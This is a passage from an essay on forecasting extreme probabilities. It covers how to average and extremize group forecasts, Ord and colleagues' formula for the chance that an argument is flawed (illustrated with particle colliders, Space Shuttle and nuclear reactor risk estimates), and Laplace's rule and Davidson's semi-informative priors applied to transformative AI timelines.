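| Geometric mean of odds | 0.98% | 0.39% | 1.3% | 0.69% |

The arithmetic mean is more than eight times the geometric mean, whereas the correction changes neither by more than a factor of two. The choice of mean also determines the direction of the correction. Extremizing raises the arithmetic mean because it is above 2%, and lowers the geometric mean because it is below 2%. Extremizing away from 50% with a slope of 1.5 would have a larger effect, cutting the geometric mean to 0.10%, but it assumes that the group started at 50%.

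The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest forecasts and barely changes when a forecast drops from 0.01% to one in a million. The geometric mean changes much more, which is useful only if the person who said "one in a million" had good reasons. A single forecast of exactly 0% would make the geometric mean 0%, whatever the other four people said. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest forecasts are, even when they reflect real knowledge.

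The best way to average forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a reader who doesn't know which of two experts to trust, when one gives 1% and the other 10%. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be that one, the reader should use the arithmetic mean, 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds would give 3.2%. But if both experts started from the same view and made errors of similar size in log-odds, the geometric mean is better, because their errors tend to cancel. The debate over transformative AI probably involves both kinds of disagreement. Forecasts of 0.01% and 30% are more likely to reflect incompatible views of how AI will develop than small errors around a shared view, which favours the arithmetic mean for the widest disagreements.

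### Gains in tournaments and losses on AI questions

The best evidence for extremizing comes from the Good Judgment Project. In its first year, 1,973 people forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. For 80 questions with two possible answers, Baron and colleagues looked for the slope away from 50% that gave the lowest Brier score.

| Forecasters | Method | Best slope | Brier score before | Brier score after |
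|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Self-rated experts | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Others | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Others | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

These results fit both explanations. The medians needed less extremizing than the means, as expected if uneven errors affect only the means. The experts' forecasts needed less than the others', presumably because the experts had more of the evidence and shaded their forecasts less toward 50%. The gains are somewhat overstated because Baron and colleagues chose the slopes using the same questions, although leaving out any one question hardly changed them.

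Extremizing didn't help every group. Baron and colleagues later found cases where the best slope was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner found that extremizing did little for teams of superforecasters, and Lichtendahl and colleagues attribute this to how well those teams share information.

Extremizing also improved forecasts on Metaculus, at least for yes-or-no questions. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) compared methods on 899 resolved questions, giving more weight to recent forecasts.

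| Method | Brier score | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| The same, extremized away from 50% (slope of 1.55) | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| The same, extremized away from 36% (slope of about 1.73) | 0.106 | 0.340 |

The last row uses a base rate of 36%, the share of the questions that ended in "yes". Sevilla acknowledges that nobody would have known this figure in advance, though it seems to have been fairly stable over time. The slope is √3, which Alur and colleagues also used for language models. Neyman and Roughgarden derived it as the best correction for large groups in the worst case, assuming that each additional forecaster adds less new information than the last. Neyman told Sevilla that he would still prefer a slope estimated from data.

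Neyman also suspects that people should extremize less when forecasts are close together, because close agreement suggests shared evidence. But Satopää and Ungar give the example of several forecasters who all say 90% based on different evidence, in which case the combined forecast should be higher than 90%. Deciding how much to extremize therefore requires knowing where the forecasters got their information, not just how closely they agree.

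On Metaculus, some of the agreement among forecasters comes from copying the community's forecast, which adds no evidence. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, point out that the site's scoring rewards this. One of them, a top-50 forecaster there, thought that a newcomer who only copied the community's forecast could reach the top 100 within a few months.

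Extremizing made forecasts worse on Metaculus's continuous AI questions, which ask for a date or quantity and let people spread probability over a range of answers. Metaculus publishes a community prediction, which is an average weighted towards recent forecasts, and a "Metaculus prediction", which comes from a proprietary algorithm. The two did about equally well on a score that limits the penalty for any one question, but the community prediction did better on the logarithmic score, which has no such limit. On the questions with the worst scores, the community was already overconfident, and extremizing increased the error.

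For a continuous question, extremizing means making the range narrower. If a bell-shaped forecast becomes narrower by a factor of 1.5, its logarithmic score improves by at most 0.41 nats, when the outcome falls exactly in the middle. If the outcome is two of the original standard deviations from the middle, the score worsens by about 2.1 nats. A few surprises can therefore cancel the gains from many good forecasts. Combined forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive carry this risk, because a narrower range may leave almost no probability for the next ten years.

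### When to shrink and when to extremize

Suppose each member of a group is overconfident, and correcting their forecasts takes a slope of g. Suppose also that the average of the corrected forecasts needs a slope of d, because the members have different evidence. If both corrections use the same target and the forecasts are averaged in log-odds, the average of the original forecasts needs a slope of g × d. If g is 0.7 and d is 1.5, the product is 1.05, so the average needs almost no correction. If g is 0.5 and d is still 1.5, the product is 0.75, so the average needs shrinking toward the target.

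A slope fitted to a group's past averages already estimates this product. Baron and colleagues fitted their slopes to uncorrected forecasts, so a slope of 2.43 includes whatever overconfidence the experts had. Multiplying it by 0.7 because individuals tend to be overconfident counts that overconfidence twice. Similarly, extremizing further after applying a fitted slope, because the members have different evidence, counts that difference twice and makes the forecast too extreme.

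Averaging also removes some of the random error that shrinking is meant to correct. If one person's forecast needs a g of 0.7 because of random error, the average of ten such forecasts with independent errors needs a g of about 0.96, which is almost no shrinking. Applying a g of 0.7 to each forecast before averaging would therefore overcorrect. But if all ten people make the same error, for example because they all underrate AI progress to the same degree, averaging removes none of it and a g of 0.7 is still right.

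These calculations suggest a working rule. One person's forecast should move towards a base rate, by an amount that depends on their record. For a group with a record, the best approach is to fit a single correction, including a base rate, to its past averages and apply no other. For a group without a record, extremizing is reasonable only if the members are probably well calibrated and worked from different evidence. Shrinking is reasonable if they probably share an error. If neither condition clearly holds, the average should stay as it is, because g × d could be above or below 1.

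Groups that forecast transformative AI have no such record. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, team discussions and reciprocal scoring also made participants' forecasts less independent, so the case for extremizing their combined forecast is weak.

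## The chance that the argument behind an extreme probability is wrong

Someone who has no past forecasts cannot use a correction fitted to them, but can still examine the argument behind an extreme probability. People who give an event one chance in a million usually base that number on an argument, such as a calculation or a theory, and even good arguments are wrong more often than one time in a million.

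### Adding the chance of a flaw

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply this idea to scientific reports on possible catastrophes. They start from the point that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, since no argument can fully allow for its own mistakes. Some arguments that look sound to experts contain serious flaws. If this one does, the calculation no longer shows how likely the event is, and the reader needs another estimate. The full probability therefore has two parts:

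P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here X is the event, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given that". P(X|A) is the calculated probability, and P(not A) is the chance that the argument is flawed. P(X|not A) is the fallback probability, which a reader would give the event if the argument were flawed.

Suppose a report calculates that a catastrophe has a 1 in a million chance of happening. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the report's argument is seriously flawed, and would give the catastrophe a 1% chance if it is. The case where the argument is sound adds 0.99 × 0.000001, or just under 1 in a million, to the reader's probability of the catastrophe. The case where it is flawed adds 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The total is about 1 in 10,000, about a hundred times the report's figure, and about 99% of it comes from the case where the argument is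 flawed.

| Calculated probability | Chance of a flaw | Fallback probability | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 10% | 1% | 1% | 9.9% |
| 99.9999% | 1% | 1% | 99.0% |

This is linear mixing, with the chance of a flaw as the weight and the fallback probability as the target. Lowering the calculated probability from one in a million to one in a billion therefore again makes almost no difference to the result. The method also barely changes a forecast of 10%, so it matters mainly near 0% and 100%. The example with two values of 0.1% comes from Ord and colleagues. They add that a report calling an event impossible has shown only that P(X|A) is zero, and its argument could still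 be flawed.

The formula gives a reason for choosing the weight and the target, but it also makes it easy to correct for the same possible error twice. A safety report usually leaves out the chance that its own method is wrong, whereas a forecaster who gives transformative AI a 0.1% chance within ten years may already have allowed for being wrong. Before applying the formula, the colleague should ask the forecaster whether the 0.1% includes that allowance.

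When an argument gives a probability close to zero, the chance that the argument is flawed raises the overall probability, because almost any estimate we would use instead is higher. Near 100%, where almost any other estimate is lower, a possible flaw reduces the overall probability. Ord and colleagues accept that for ordinary probabilities, a possible flaw only adds uncertainty and could just as well lower the figure as raise it.

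### Errors in theory, model and calculation

To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. A theory or model only has to be accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's mechanics will do for an asteroid's path but not for an electron's. If calculation errors are independent of the rest, then

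P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

where T and M mean that the theory and the model are adequate, and C means that the calculations are correct. With values of 99.9%, 99% and 99.9%, the argument has a 98.8% chance of being sound.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age is an example of a failed theory. He calculated 20 to 40 million years from the flow of heat out of the Earth, but nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat inside it. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 is an example of a failed model. Its designers understood the physics but left out the contribution of lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. A calculation error destroyed a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

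For the frequency of errors, Ord and colleagues rely on several rough substitutes:

| Type of error | Estimated frequency |
|---|---|
| Papers that journals would retract if all of them received the scrutiny of top journals | 0.1% to 1% |
| Wrong doses when hospital staff give drugs | 1% to 2% |
| Flawed statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | about 11% |
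| Spreadsheets in real-world use that contain errors | about 88% |

Ord and colleagues consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation reasonable. But these figures measure very different things. Most of the errors in the two journals came from rounding or copying, and many would leave a paper's conclusion intact. Someone who counts every slip as a flaw should therefore use a fallback probability close to the calculated one. Journals retract papers only for serious problems that somebody notices, so retraction rates probably understate how common serious flaws are. Ord and colleagues also have no comparable rates for theories and models. The Kelvin and Castle Bravo cases show that theories and models can fail, but nobody has counted the ones that held up.

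### Particle colliders

One fear about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle collider in New York State, was that it might destroy the Earth by creating "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the planet into more of the same. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, yet the Moon and stars survive. A 1999 calculation put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

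Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that calculation. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument. Nobody could observe that their own planet had been destroyed, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. When they corrected for this, they put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original limit, so the flaw did not mean that the danger was greater.

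The debate about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva lasted longer. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how the reasons for thinking the collider safe kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might. CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, argued in a 2003 report that any black holes would evaporate almost at once, but a prominent physicist questioned that theory the following year. CERN then commissioned new work, which appeared in 2008.

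The 2008 paper, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, gave several reasons why black holes would not be dangerous. Black holes should evaporate. If they didn't, they would be dangerous only if they could also lose their electric charge quickly, which is unlikely. Even if they could, they would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can see. Ord and colleagues regard this as much stronger than a single argument, because a flaw in one part need not affect the others.

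Ord and colleagues still thought the collider's safety argument insufficient. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people, so keeping the expected number of deaths below 1,000 requires a probability of disaster below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the probability of disaster given such a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a further argument. Johnson borrows their error rates and suggests a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance of error, though he says that an error in the safety argument would not necessarily make the collider dangerous.

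The history supports both parts of that view. Physicists abandoned or doubted two of their arguments within five years, so the chance of a flaw in any one of them was not tiny. But they found other reasons to expect safety, which suggests that the fallback probability was low. Johnson thinks the pattern could also mean that CERN's physicists were looking for support for a conclusion they had already reached. The collider's safe operation since then is weak evidence about the size of the risk, because a safe outcome was almost certain whether the risk was 1 in a million or 1 in a trillion.

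### Space Shuttles and nuclear reactors

Engineers have had more chances to compare small calculated risks with experience. After the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure meant that NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Feynman compared that figure with the record of solid-fuel rockets, which had failed in 121 of nearly 2,900 flights.

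The Shuttle flew 135 times before NASA retired it in 2011, and two of those flights destroyed the vehicle and killed the crew. The chance of at least two such losses in 135 flights is about 39% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, and about 1 in a million if the risk is 1 in 100,000.

NASA's managers relied on what they called engineering judgment, so this was not simply a careful calculation with a hidden flaw. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes a former head of reliability at the agency as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything." Accounts of the official figure also differ. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, NASA's director of Shuttle operations later gave the pre-accident estimate as 1 in 10,000. A study for NASA immediately after the accident estimated the risk at 1 in 78.

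More careful estimates were also too low, but by less. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett use a later NASA analysis that drew on knowledge gained from both accidents and put the risk of the first flight at 1 in 12. They estimate that just before Challenger's last flight, the true risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found at the time. Engineers already knew that cold could damage the rubber seals that failed, but they underestimated the danger.

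Successful flights did not remove such flaws. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, and dropped substantially only after accidents revealed its main causes. Feynman complained that officials had treated earlier flights with damaged seals as evidence of safety, and compared this to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

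Nuclear reactors show a similar gap. The Reactor Safety Study, a detailed American assessment from 1975, predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year). Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents worldwide in 15,080 reactor-years by the end of 2012, about four times the predicted rate. They attribute two of them to causes that the study had left out: poor control-room instruments at Three Mile Island and operators' actions at Chernobyl. However, the size of the gap depends on which reactors one counts, because the prediction was for American reactors and only Three Mile Island was in the United States.

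The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* still lists only three significant accidents in more than 20,000 reactor-years, or about one per 7,000 reactor-years. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* uses a broader definition and counts ten core melts in about 19,000 reactor-years, or one per 1,900.

Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, also compare the predicted and actual numbers of large radiation releases. Even with a cautious calculated rate of 1 in 100,000 reactor-years, they would have expected about 0.1 releases by then. They count between two and four, depending on whether the three damaged reactors at Fukushima count separately. If the calculated rate were right, the chance of two or more independent releases would have been about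 0.5%. They warn that so few releases cannot support broad conclusions.

| Estimate | Estimated risk | Later evidence | How many times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA managers, loss of a Shuttle | 1 in 100,000 flights | 2 in 135 flights | about 1,500 |
| 1982 estimate for NASA, loss of a Shuttle | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 flights | 1 in 12 for the first flight, in hindsight | 80 to 800 |
| Reactor Safety Study, core melt | 1 in 20,000 reactor-years | 3 in 15,080 reactor-years | about 4 |
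| Cautious figure for a large release | 1 in 100,000 reactor-years | 2 to 4 in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years | 13 to 40 |

The smaller estimates in the table tend to be further off, though the table contains only a few cases, which people remember because of disasters. Similarly, Sornette and colleagues compared older risk models with a database of 99 nuclear incidents and found that the models underestimated the frequency of incidents costing more than $1 billion by a factor of about 100. They suggest that the models miss cascades, in which one failure causes further and larger ones.

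Cross and Vesely also point out, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, that risk assessments usually describe a mature vehicle whose early faults engineers have already fixed, so they can understate the risk of a new rocket. Benjamin and colleagues therefore suggest multiplying the calculated risk of a new system by two to ten, depending on factors such as time pressure and new technology. They suggest no increase once the system has completed at least 125 flights or other cycles of operation and its risk has levelled off.

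These multipliers come from systems whose risks were mostly far above 1 in a million. Multiplying a calculated probability of 1 in a billion by ten gives only 1 in 100 million, whereas Ord and colleagues' formula could raise it to 1 in 10,000. The engineering record supports some increase but can't show which method is better for such small probabilities.

### A million similar statements

Feynman's daily launches turn a small probability into a number of attempts that people can imagine. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander does the same for AI forecasts in "On Overconfidence", an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. He was responding to complaints about an online AI risk calculator, which asked for the chance of dangerous superintelligence within a century and offered no answer below 0.01%. One commenter wanted to put the chance of human-level AI this century at 1 in a million or less.

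Alexander asks whether such a person could make a million similar statements about the next century of technology and be wrong only once. At 25 statements to a page, the statements would fill about 27 books the length of *War and Peace*. He also describes the test as a bet in which the forecaster wins $1 for every correct statement and loses $1 million for every wrong one. He thinks almost nobody could pass, because people in quizzes are so often wrong when they claim to be nearly certain.

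He also lists ways in which the commenter could be wrong. If there is a 1% chance that genetic engineering will produce people far more intelligent than anyone today, and a 1% chance that they would then build human-level AI within the century, that route alone has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Anyone who says 1 in a million has to believe that all such routes combined, including ones they have never considered, have a probability of no more than 1 in a million. Listing specific routes is often more useful than choosing a general chance of error, because the forecaster can dispute each number.

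Some of his evidence is weaker. He mentions eminent people who declared a technology impossible shortly before somebody built it, such as the astronomer who dismissed hot-air balloons less than a year before the first flight. Such lists leave out the impossible-sounding inventions that were never built, so they don't show how often such claims are wrong.

If the test uses a million independent statements, each with a 1 in a million chance of error, there will be one error on average but a 26% chance of two or more, so two errors would not prove the forecaster overconfident. Statements about technology tend to be right or wrong together, so a clean record would prove very little.

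Choosing the similar statements is harder. They should rest on the same kind of reasoning as the original, not just have the same probability. A million statements that particular lottery tickets will lose would provide no evidence about the commenter's ability to predict AI.

### Lottery tickets, coin tosses and minor candidates

Alexander agrees that people are sometimes right to say "1 in a million", and gives the lottery as an example. With 100 million tickets and one winner, he could name a million ticket holders, predict that each will lose, and expect almost no errors. The formula gives the same answer. There may well be a 1% chance that the organisers have rigged the draw, but without evidence that they rigged it for this ticket, the fallback probability is still about 1 in 100 million.

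The calculated probability of a long conjunction, meaning a claim that many things will all happen, can be less reliable. The chance that 20 fair coins all land heads is 1 in 1,048,576. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody has supplied two-headed coins, the probability of all heads rises to about 1 in 1,000. That possibility barely changes the probability of one particular jumbled sequence of heads and tails, because two-headed coins could not produce it. The effect of a likely flaw therefore depends on whether it would favour the event.

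Counting possibilities without asking whether they are equally likely can give the wrong probability. About 150 million Americans were eligible for the presidency before the 2016 election, but as Alexander points out, it would have been absurd to give Hillary Clinton a 1 in 150 million chance of winning, because she was ahead in the polls.

A named minor candidate deserves a much lower probability, though still not one based on counting citizens. Suppose a forecaster sees a 1% chance of a serious flaw in the case for expecting a major candidate to win. Suppose also that, if the flaw exists, 20 minor candidates have a combined 5% chance of winning, and the forecaster has no reason to favor any of them. The possible flaw then gives each one a probability of 0.01 × 0.05 ÷ 20, or 1 in 40,000. Evidence that one of them was gaining support would be a reason to raise that candidate's share.

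Critics of Ord and colleagues worried that the argument would make even dropping a pencil unacceptable, since nobody can rule out that this would destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. CERN's defenders made a similar complaint, joking that quantum physics also allows the collider to produce dragons. Johnson rejects the comparison because the collider's critics had described a specific way it could cause harm, based on theories that physicists took seriously.

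### Rewording the event

A more basic objection is that rewording a forecast can make any probability extreme or moderate. A 99% chance that transformative AI will arrive tomorrow sounds absurdly confident. The chance that it will arrive tomorrow and a coin will land heads is then 49.5%, which sounds moderate but depends on the same absurd belief. Similarly, adding "and 20 coins all land heads" to an ordinary forecast makes its probability tiny without making the forecaster any more confident about AI.

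Rules that use only the stated probability fail this test. Shrinking 99% towards 50% in log-odds, with a g of 0.7, gives 96.1%, so the chance of both arrival and heads should be half that, or 48.1%. Applying the rule directly to the unadjusted chance of both, 49.5%, gives 49.7%. The argument-failure formula avoids this contradiction if the user also works out the fallback probability for the reworded event. With a 10% chance of a flaw and a 50% fallback for arrival, 99% becomes 94.1%. For arrival and heads, the fallback is 25% and the result is 47.05%, exactly half of 94.1%.

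We can therefore answer the objection by correcting the belief about AI first and then recalculating everything that depends on it. An extreme number is a useful warning sign, but the reasoning behind a moderate number may need just as much correction.

### Flawed arguments for unlikely events

Many bad arguments have true conclusions. If a proof that a bridge is safe contains an arithmetic error, the bridge will probably still stand. Someone who finds a 1% chance of a flaw in a safety report and concludes that the danger is 1% has assumed that disaster is certain if the report is flawed.

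The formula already allows for this by keeping the two numbers separate, but its answer is only as reliable as the fallback. For the 1 in a million report, lowering the fallback from 1% to 0.01% lowers the answer from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 500,000. A fallback for transformative AI has to come from a source other than the disputed argument, such as a base rate for new technologies.

Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Suppose a report gives a probability of 1 in a billion. If there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are mistaken and readers should accept that figure, and a 10% chance that the right figure is 1 in a million, the combined probability is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

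### Tiny probabilities in large systems

From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* criticizes the habit of giving an unprecedented AI catastrophe at least a 1% chance because smaller disasters have happened. It argues that tiny probabilities are common in large systems. For example, forty coins all land heads less than once in a trillion attempts. In many large mathematical networks, a property is almost certain on one side of a threshold and almost impossible on the other. The essay adds that past scientific and industrial revolutions all ran into diminishing returns.

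The essay attributes to Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, the counter-argument that however large the system is, a person's reasoning about it is a small and fallible process, so the person should not be that sure. The essay's author replies that evidence supports the historical patterns and mathematical models, and that critics should have to produce contrary evidence or identify a specific flaw in the method.

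A universal minimum of 1% is impossible, but the examples don't show that AI resembles 40 fair and independent coins, and a critic would question that assumption. Thresholds also make a small doubt more important. If a forecaster is 90% sure that AI development is on the side of a threshold where catastrophe has a 1 in a million chance, and gives a 10% chance to the side where catastrophe is almost certain, the overall probability of catastrophe is about 10%.

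Requiring a definite flaw is also too strict. Before the test, the designers of Castle Bravo could have asked how often similar models had failed, even though they could not have named the error in their own model. The few industrial revolutions on record are far too small a sample to support a probability of 1 in a million, even if all of them slowed down.

### When an extreme probability is justified

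An extreme probability is justified when the chance of a flaw in the argument, multiplied by the fallback probability, is small compared with the stated number. If the stated number is 1 in a million and the fallback is 1%, the chance of a serious flaw must be well below 1 in 10,000. If the chance of a flaw is instead 1%, the fallback must be well below 1 in 10,000.

Sometimes the fallback probability is low because there are many possible outcomes and no reason to expect this one, as with a lottery ticket. In other cases it is low because there is a long enough record without failures. Alexander supposes that 5,000 mathematical theorems have each survived about 200 years of scrutiny, which makes a million theorem-years without a failure. That supports a yearly risk of failure of at most about 3 in a million per theorem, at 95% confidence, if the theorem in question has received similar scrutiny.

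Using independent arguments can also reduce the risk from a flaw in any one of them. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. If the event would have a 1% chance of happening in that case, the chance that both arguments are wrong and the event happens is about 1 in a million. A 0.1% chance of a mistake that would ruin both arguments raises this to about 1 in 90,000. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, checking the theory against smaller and more common accidents, and appointing a team to argue that the danger is real. They believe these steps could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude, but have no measurements to confirm it.

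Suppose the fallback probability of transformative AI arriving within ten years, meaning the probability if the forecaster's argument is flawed, is 5%. A forecast of 0.1% is then defensible only if the argument against arrival has at most a 2% chance of being flawed, even if a sound argument would rule arrival out completely. A forecast of 99.9% requires the argument for arrival to have at most about a 0.1% chance of being flawed, because the fallback probability of non-arrival is 95%. If the fallback probability of arrival were 95% instead, the stricter limit would apply to the 0.1% forecast.

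## Base rates for technologies that do not yet exist

The 5% fallback probability in the last example was an assumption. We can't get a better number from the past frequency of transformative AI, which is zero, as it was for aeroplanes in 1902. Mathematicians have long had a method for estimating the probability of something that has never happened, but applying it to AI requires choices that can change the answer more than a hundredfold.

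### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown probability of success, p, and assumed that every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally likely before any observations.

The same reasoning works for a run of failures. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging this over all values of p gives

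∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

Similarly, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), the chance that the next m trials all fail when the first n have failed. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P(at least one success in the next m trials) = m/(n + m + 1)

AI became a research field at a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) was one of its aims from the start. If each year since then counts as a failed trial, n is 70, and the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%.

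The only fact about AI in this calculation is that researchers have pursued the goal for 70 years without success. Laplace's rule would also give 12% to any other goal with the same record, however easy or hard it was. For 20 such goals, it would imply two or three successes in the next decade.

### When to start counting, and what to count

The result depends heavily on the start date. The dates in the table come from Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. The probabilities come from applying Laplace's rule to each date as of 2026.

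| Start date | Reason for starting there | Years without success | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $1 billion could buy roughly the computing power of a human brain | 26 | 27% |
| 1956 | AI became a research field | 70 | 12% |
| 1945 | First digital computer | 81 | 11% |
| 1650 | Philosophers began trying to express reasoning in symbols | 376 | 2.6% |
| 5000 BC | People were already trying to automate some of their work | about 7,000 | 0.14% |

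The last row is misleading because it gives a year in the Bronze Age as much weight as a year in the age of computers. Davidson corrects for this by weighting earlier years by population, economic growth or technological progress. The period from 5000 BC to 1956 then counts as between 139 and 220 modern years, and Laplace's rule gives a probability between 3.3% and 4.5% for the next decade. So this method doesn't give a probability as low as 0.1%, even if we assume that humanity has always been trying to build AGI.

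Research effort may be a better measure than time, since far more people work on AI now than in 1957. When there are many trials, the probability from Laplace's rule is roughly the number of future trials in the forecast period divided by the number of all trials, past and future, up to the end of that period. If each calendar year is a trial, that is 10 out of 80. Suppose instead that each trial is one year of work by one researcher, and that the total work done to date grows by 11% a year, about the recent growth rate of AI papers when Davidson wrote. In ten years the total will be 2.8 times as large as it is now. About 65% of that total will have been done in the coming decade, so the rule gives a probability of about 65%.

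Counting each researcher-year as one trial assumes that the millionth year of work is as likely to produce AGI as the tenth. Davidson prefers to define a trial as a 1% increase in the total research done so far, so going from 100 to 101 researcher-years counts as much as going from 100,000 to 101,000. This definition allows for discoveries becoming harder to find, and it suits someone who doesn't know even roughly how much research AGI needs. If research grows at a steady rate, every year contains the same number of trials, and Laplace's rule again gives about 12%. The increase from 12% to 65% comes from assuming that extra research never becomes less productive.

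### Why Davidson rejects a 50% first trial

Before any failures, Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success. With one-year trials, it would have given AGI in 1956 a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The length of a trial is arbitrary, yet the ten-year figure would have been 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. Davidson objects that ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly, which people already knew in 1956. The 12% for the next decade is still too high for the same reason, because only the failures so far lower the estimate.

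He therefore replaces the 50% with a first-trial probability of 1/N, chosen from the history of comparable projects. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(N + n), and the formula becomes

P(at least one success in the next m trials) = m/(N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. For any N, there is an even chance of success within the first N − 1 trials. Davidson calls his version a "semi-informative prior" because it uses some general knowledge about research but nothing about how AI works or how well it performs.

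Davidson's central first-trial probability, with each calendar year counted as a trial, is 1 in 300, and his preferred range is 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. For the ten years from 2026, the central value gives a forecast of 2.6%, and the range gives 0.9% to 5.6%. The start date now matters much less. Moving it from 1956 to 2000 raises the central forecast only from 2.6% to 3.0%.

Past failures also matter less when the starting chance is low. Under Laplace's rule, 70 failures cut the chance for the next year from 1/2 to 1/72. If the chance started at 1/300, they cut it only to 1/370, because someone who expected a long wait learns little from 70 years without success. So "we have tried for decades and failed" is a weak argument for a very small probability. The formula gives 0.1% for the next ten years only if N is about 9,900, which means believing in 1956 that AGI would probably take almost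 10,000 years. Davidson thinks that even a starting chance of 1 in 3,000 would be hard to justify. A forecaster who says 0.1% therefore needs evidence about AI itself. A forecaster who says 99.9% needs it too, since even Laplace's rule with a start date of 2000 gives only 27% for the same ten years.

The formula also assumes a rate at which people lower their estimates as failures accumulate. Assuming a faster rate reduces Davidson's central calendar-year forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%, a much smaller effect than that of changing N.

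### Setting the first-trial probability from past cases

Davidson uses four reference classes to choose N. The last column of the table applies his formula to the ten years from 2026.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | At least 1 in 3,000; cautious estimate 1 in 300; optimistic estimate 1 in 50 | At least 0.3%; 2.6%; 7.8% |
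| Technologies that transformed work and society | At most 1 in 130 | At most 4.8% |
| Other transformative technologies that researchers are trying to build now | At most 1 in 100 | At most 5.6% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | 4.0% |

He gives the most weight to ambitious research goals. His list has 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Open Philanthropy's summary of the report mentions nuclear physics, where scientists didn't know about the strong nuclear force in 1930 but had built an atomic bomb by 1945. The summary also notes that the examples are biased because they leave out goals that researchers never reached. If there were three failures lasting a century or more for every success on the list, at most 25% of such goals would succeed within 100 years. His cautious estimate of 1 in 300 is based on that success rate, so it already allows for many missing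 failures, but nobody has counted how many there were.

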